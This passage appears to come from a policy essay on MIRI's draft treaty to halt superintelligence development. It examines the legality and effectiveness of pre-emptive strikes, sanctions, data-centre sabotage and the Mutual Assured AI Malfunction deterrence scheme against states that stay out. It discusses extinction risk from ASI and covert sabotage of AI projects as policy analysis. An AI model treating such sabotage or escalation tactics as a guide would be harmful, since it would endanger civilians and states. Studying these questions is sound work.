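Defenders of pre-emption can reply that imminence should depend on when the last chance to prevent the harm will pass. The American, British and Australian governments have taken a similar view of terrorist plots. If nobody could stop an ASI once it existed, the last chance would come before its developers finished training it. This is a good answer to the objection about timing, but the three governments were dealing with groups that meant to attack them.

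Grimal and Pollard (2022) would also loosen the imminence requirement, partly because they expect AI to help states judge when force is necessary and protect civilians when using it. Their argument is about AI that advises the state using force, so it only indirectly supports attacking a state for building AI. Every state would also have the wider right of pre-emption, including those that might accuse the United States or China of breaking the agreement. For this reason, a UN panel recommended in 2004 that states bring non-imminent threats to the Security Council.

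The coalition could instead plead necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. The 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues argue is intolerable would not meet this standard, although MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building ASI with present methods. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, which most lawyers think include the ban on aggression. It might therefore excuse some sabotage that falls short of force, but not an airstrike.

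Even if the coalition could claim self-defence, it would have to show that peaceful means were inadequate. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the coalition would need to offer the holdout such an arrangement before attacking, unless it had no time. Article 51 of the UN Charter also requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, whereas Article XII of the draft treaty requires only a public statement, which the acting party may delay.

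Legal objections may not restrain the coalition's leading members. After attacking Iran in 2026, the United States sent the Security Council a letter invoking Article 51 of the UN Charter. Finucane (2026), in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, argued that the letter failed to identify a legal basis for the attack. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* places the attack in a pattern of the United States treating the ban on force as optional. Legality would still affect how much help the coalition received. Article I of the draft treaty obliges parties not to impede "reasonable measures", and a party that disapproved of a strike could argue that an unlawful attack is not reasonable.

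### Data centres as targets

A state with a valid claim to self-defence would still need to choose a lawful target. In 2026 Iran bombed data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. An analysis in the online legal journal Just Security concluded that the bombing started an international armed conflict, so the law of armed conflict applied whether or not Iran had a right to use force. The same law would apply if a treaty member bombed a data centre in a state that had refused to join.

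Under that law, attackers may target only military objectives, which are roughly things that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. A data centre training a model for the holdout's army could qualify, but a commercial one probably would not. Even if its model endangered everyone, the danger would not come from its contribution to the holdout's military action. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines similar questions raised by Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres.

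Data centres are also closely tied to civilian life. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) stresses this and calls the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Article XII requires parties to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter because it forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, whatever the mission requires.

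The harm a strike would do depends partly on where the holdout puts its chips. Article V calls for parties to keep AI chips apart from other computers, but a holdout could house them alongside the servers that run its banks and hospitals. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that such peacetime decisions may determine the risks civilians face once a war begins.

### The Security Council

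The Security Council could supply the authority the draft lacks. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare an ASI project a threat to peace, impose sanctions that every member must apply, and authorise force. Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII as a precedent for Article XII, but Article XII leaves the decision to each party rather than to the Council.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. Even if the United States and China sponsored it together, any of the other three could veto it to protect itself or an ally. This route is more promising against a small, isolated state, but of little use against a holdout that has a veto or an ally with one.

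Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2004, is a possible model. It requires every state to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, and it binds even states that never joined the NPT. A similar resolution on AI could require all UN members to ban training above the draft's thresholds and to declare large chip clusters. A holdout that ignored it would violate an obligation of its own, which would solve the problem with Article XII's wording.

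A Security Council resolution banning ASI, modelled on Resolution 1540, would be harder to pass than 1540 was because it would restrict governments' own programmes. Resolution 1540 mainly concerns private groups, and it still drew complaints that the Council was legislating for the whole world. It also does not authorise force, so a resolution modelled on it would not either. The Council would have to vote again before anyone could use force to enforce the ban, and a permanent member that had supported the ban could still veto its enforcement.

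## Would holdouts join, or be deterred?

If the Security Council does not act, the coalition has three ways to deal with a holdout. It can reward the holdout for joining, threaten to punish it for pursuing ASI, or make sure that any ASI project there fails. A simple model shows how the three interact. Suppose the holdout's government expects a benefit B from joining, a gain G from building an ASI it controls, and a cost C from the coalition's penalties. It also believes that the coalition has a probability p of stopping its project. It does better by joining if

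B > (1 − p) × G − C

Rewards raise B, penalties raise C and prevention raises p. If the government values success at 100 times the benefit of joining, and there are no penalties, the coalition needs more than a 99% chance of stopping the project to make joining the better choice. Penalties worth ten times the benefit of joining lower that to 89%. But if the government values success at 1,000 times the benefit, the coalition still needs a chance of almost 99% with the same penalties. A government that expects ASI to kill everyone has nothing to gain from building it, so threats aren't needed to deter it, though it may still stay out to avoid the burdens of membership.

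### Rewards and penalties

The draft's main reward for joining is permission to own, make and buy AI chips under supervision without fear of attack. Scher and colleagues call this a positive incentive. In its post on non-parties, MIRI adds access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. States that stay out would lose their supply of chips and face import bans on their AI services, restrictions on raw materials for their AI industry and, if necessary, general sanctions.

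These incentives work best on states that have an AI industry to lose. MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. A country with no such industry gains little from being allowed to keep chips and loses little from an import ban. Shared computing and technical help would matter more to it, but none of the fifteen articles guarantees either. Article IV of the NPT, by contrast, promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The draft also lets non-parties rent chips in member states, which makes shared computing a weaker reason to join. Negotiators could give members cheaper or priority access, which would reward joining without pushing outsiders towards chips that nobody monitors.

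MIRI's plan aims to deny holdouts researchers as well as chips. Article VIII forbids parties and their citizens from funding, equipping or providing training for banned research anywhere. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to continue such work. It also wants the coalition to pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. It began finding peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists in 1994.

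### Deterrence or defeat

The draft treaty and an essay published the same month appear to disagree about whether threats would work. The draft's commentary on Article XII calls deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), by David Abecassis, one of the draft's four authors, argues that the creation of superintelligence "cannot be addressed through deterrence". Abecassis expects some powerful actors to want ASI so much that no threat would stop them. He argues that the concerned states would have to defeat these actors, as the Allies defeated the Axis, by making it impossible for anyone to build ASI unsafely. A footnote adds that such actors may not exist and that fear of them may be enough.

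The two positions are mostly compatible. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), also by Abecassis, distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens a government with harm if it acts, from deterrence by denial, which convinces it that the act will fail. Denial and defeat both require the ability to find and disable a holdout's chips. That ability deters a government that weighs its chances and expects to fail, and it stops one that carries on regardless. The positions still differ on how often the coalition would have to use force. If Abecassis is right, parties should expect to carry out attacks and prepare for retaliation, which makes joining the coalition a greater burden.

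The wartime comparison has a problem with timing. Abecassis lists seven alliances between rivals, including the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union, which had signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in 1939, joined only after Germany invaded in June 1941. On MIRI's view of ASI, states that waited for an attack would be too late. Abecassis concedes that the threat may not look clear or external, but hopes it will become clearer in time.

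### Earlier attempts to stop weapons programmes

Scher and colleagues cite nuclear history both for the use of force and for the failure of pressure:

| State | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea (left the NPT in 2003) | UN sanctions from 2006 | Six nuclear tests by 2017; it still has the weapons |
| Iran (NPT member) | UN sanctions from 2006; the Stuxnet cyberattack, discovered in 2010; Israeli and American strikes in June 2025; another American attack in 2026 | Accepted limits in 2015, then exceeded them after the United States left the deal in 2018 |
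| Iraq (NPT member) | War in 1991, then inspections and sanctions; bombing in December 1998 | Lost its weapons programmes; the United States invaded in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed |
| India and Pakistan (never joined) | American sanctions after their 1998 tests | Kept their weapons; the United States lifted most of the sanctions in 2001 |
| Israel (never joined) | Little lasting pressure | Has never acknowledged its weapons |

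MIRI's post calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology, but North Korea is a weak example. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences it faced did not stop it. Its case shows that even a very poor government can endure sanctions for decades if it thinks a weapon guarantees its survival. The coalition would have one advantage that North Korea's opponents lacked, because a country can mine its own uranium much more easily than it can make its own AI chips.

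Iran's nuclear program shows how briefly sabotage may delay a holdout. According to *Refining MAIM*, the Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The 2015 nuclear deal achieved more, since Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and admitted inspectors in return for sanctions relief. But the United States abandoned the deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, so a holdout would have reason to doubt any rewards the coalition promised.

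Force also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who months later still could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran's bombing of Gulf data centres in 2026 suggests that a coalition that attacks a holdout's chips may lose some of its own. Large data centres are easier to hit than buried enrichment plants, but copies of a model stored elsewhere would survive an airstrike.

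In Iraq, inspectors dismantled the weapons programmes, but only after the country had lost a war. They left just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for four years, during which American and British intelligence agencies wrongly became convinced that Iraq was rearming. A coalition without inspectors in a holdout state could make the same mistake about a data centre there.

India's experience shows that penalties can weaken when a leading state wants the holdout as a partner. In 2008, after American lobbying, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on nuclear exports to countries that refuse full inspections. The United States or China might similarly excuse a friendly holdout from the chip controls.

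The best precedent for drawing states in is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. It banned trade in those chemicals with non-parties, starting with imports in 1990. That year its members also agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for financial help, and every UN member now belongs. The trade limits and the money worked together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The protocol also lets members trade with a non-party that demonstrably follows the rules. A similar clause in the draft treaty would solve the problem of selling chipmaking equipment to Taiwan.

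The comparison with ozone-depleting chemicals is weaker for governments that want ASI for military power. Companies found substitutes for most of those chemicals, and no government saw the chemicals as a way to dominate the world. Existing AI models could be enough for a state that mainly wants better public services or a more productive economy, but not for one that wants military supremacy.

### Three hard cases

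A small state with few chips is the easiest of the difficult cases. The coalition can cut off its supply, and modest payments might outweigh what it would gain by staying out. The greater danger is that someone else uses it as a base. A commenter on a MIRI post about cheating asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from recruiting researchers and buying up chips. A cartel cannot join the agreement, and trade sanctions would do little to an organisation that already makes its money by smuggling. MIRI replied that the coalition would suppress chip smuggling, that few people have the necessary skills, and that social pressure would keep most of them from defecting.

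That reply depends on how many chips escape monitoring. The post's guess is between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even a fraction of the lower figure would be enough to pass the Strict Threshold. A small state's help in searching its own territory is therefore worth paying for, even if its government has no interest in AI.

A nuclear-armed state with its own chip supply would be much harder to stop. Apart from the United States and China, no nuclear power is close to making state-of-the-art AI chips on its own, but one could try during a halt that might last decades. Denying it chips would not work, sanctions might work no better than they did against North Korea, and an attack could start a nuclear war. MIRI expects leaders who understood the danger to warn the state that unless it accepts monitoring, the coalition may destroy its AI infrastructure, even if the state would treat that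 as a reason to retaliate.

The ultimatum's credibility depends on how dangerous the coalition's leaders think ASI is. Risking nuclear war to prevent ASI is rational if they are sure it would kill everyone, but if they put the chance at 10%, the holdout may reasonably suspect a bluff. Scher and colleagues accept that states with substantial military and economic power will join only if it serves their interests, and they leave open who else might sit on the Executive Council. A seat would be a strong incentive to join, but the Council works by consensus, so each new member could block its decisions.

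The last case is that the United States or China itself refuses to join. Scher and colleagues state that no agreement is viable without both, so the draft has no plan for a coalition that includes only one. A discouraging precedent is the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, with penalties that no veto could block. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. The draft avoids both problems by giving each power a veto and halting both at once, but both must still want a halt.

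MIRI proposes starting with smaller steps. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and would track chips within their own borders. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits they could verify. These steps would be useful even if no treaty followed. They would build trust with an undecided government but would do little to stop one determined to build superintelligence first.

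### Sabotage without a halt

If one superpower refused, the world might end up with something like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines this as a standoff in which each state expects rivals to sabotage any project that threatens the rivals' survival. The sabotage would begin with espionage and covert interference, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. MAIM has no holdouts because there is nothing to join, and the threat applies to every state. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on denying chips to terrorists and small "pariah states", because these may not respond to threats.

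They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and because states would break a treaty that lacked verification and the threat of force. MIRI's draft includes both, so the second objection applies to it much less than to a voluntary moratorium.

In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI mainly criticizes MAIM for failing several conditions for successful deterrence. The forbidden act must require crossing a red line that rivals can monitor and communicate clearly. Rivals must be able and willing to respond, the penalty must outweigh the gain, and the target must take both into account. Hendrycks's suggested red line, fully automated AI research, might leave rivals too little time to respond, and a state could approach it gradually. The draft treaty's limits on chips and computation are clearer and come much earlier.

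But Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, and reports never having seen it stop AI development in a tabletop exercise. This counts against the draft too, because the draft relies on the same methods against a determined holdout. Its prospects are better only to the extent that chip controls keep the holdout's project small enough to destroy.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that automated research would probably take months or years to produce ASI, and that ambiguous red lines can still deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND object that a state loses its project whether it gives in or suffers sabotage, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the state down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection. The draft treaty has a stronger answer, because a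 state that gives in can keep its chips and use them for permitted work.

Rehman and colleagues also warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this risk comes from the race to ASI, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They are partly right, but a policy of pre-emptive attack makes each mistake more dangerous. The draft reduces the risk among its parties through inspections and fixed limits. It reduces the risk much less for a holdout, because the coalition would have to judge the holdout's data centres from outside.

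Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts a 70% chance on China expecting an American ASI to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance on China then using sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance on the United States then backing down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow a superpower. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that threats alone are a poor substitute for persuading both superpowers to join.

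Another proposal, from late 2025, treats the superpowers as the likely holdouts. Middle powers would band together and press them to join a verification regime. One advantage is that the middle powers could start without the United States or China. Some also have leverage, since the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands and South Korea. But several of them rely on the United States for their defence, and cutting off China would give it more reason to complete its own supply chain. Their pressure seems more likely to persuade a hesitant superpower to negotiate than to stop one that has decided to race.

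### Fairness and political will

Middle powers may also object to the draft because it gives the United States and China so much power. The two would control the Council, approve training runs, and receive all the information the CTB collects. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can act quickly and reflects where power over AI lies. That is a reasonable case for efficiency, but it gives a government that distrusts both countries little reason to join.

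Still, the draft is fairer than the NPT in one important way, because it forbids ASI to everyone, including Council members, while the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Negotiators could make the draft even fairer by giving other parties a vote on amendments or a guaranteed share of computing.

None of this matters unless leaders want an agreement, and Scher and colleagues still say in the version they published in July 2026 that the political will does not exist. MIRI argues that support for a policy can appear suddenly, perhaps after a near miss, a surge of public concern or policymakers changing their minds. That does happen, but a frightening demonstration of what AI can do might equally convince a government that it must build superintelligence first.

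A commenter on MIRI's coalition essay points out that leaders may not need to share MIRI's view of alignment, because fear of an AI under a rival's control could also unite them. This reasoning should appeal most to countries that are behind. The leading country may conclude that staying ahead is safest, unless it expects its rivals to catch up or attack before it finishes building superintelligence.
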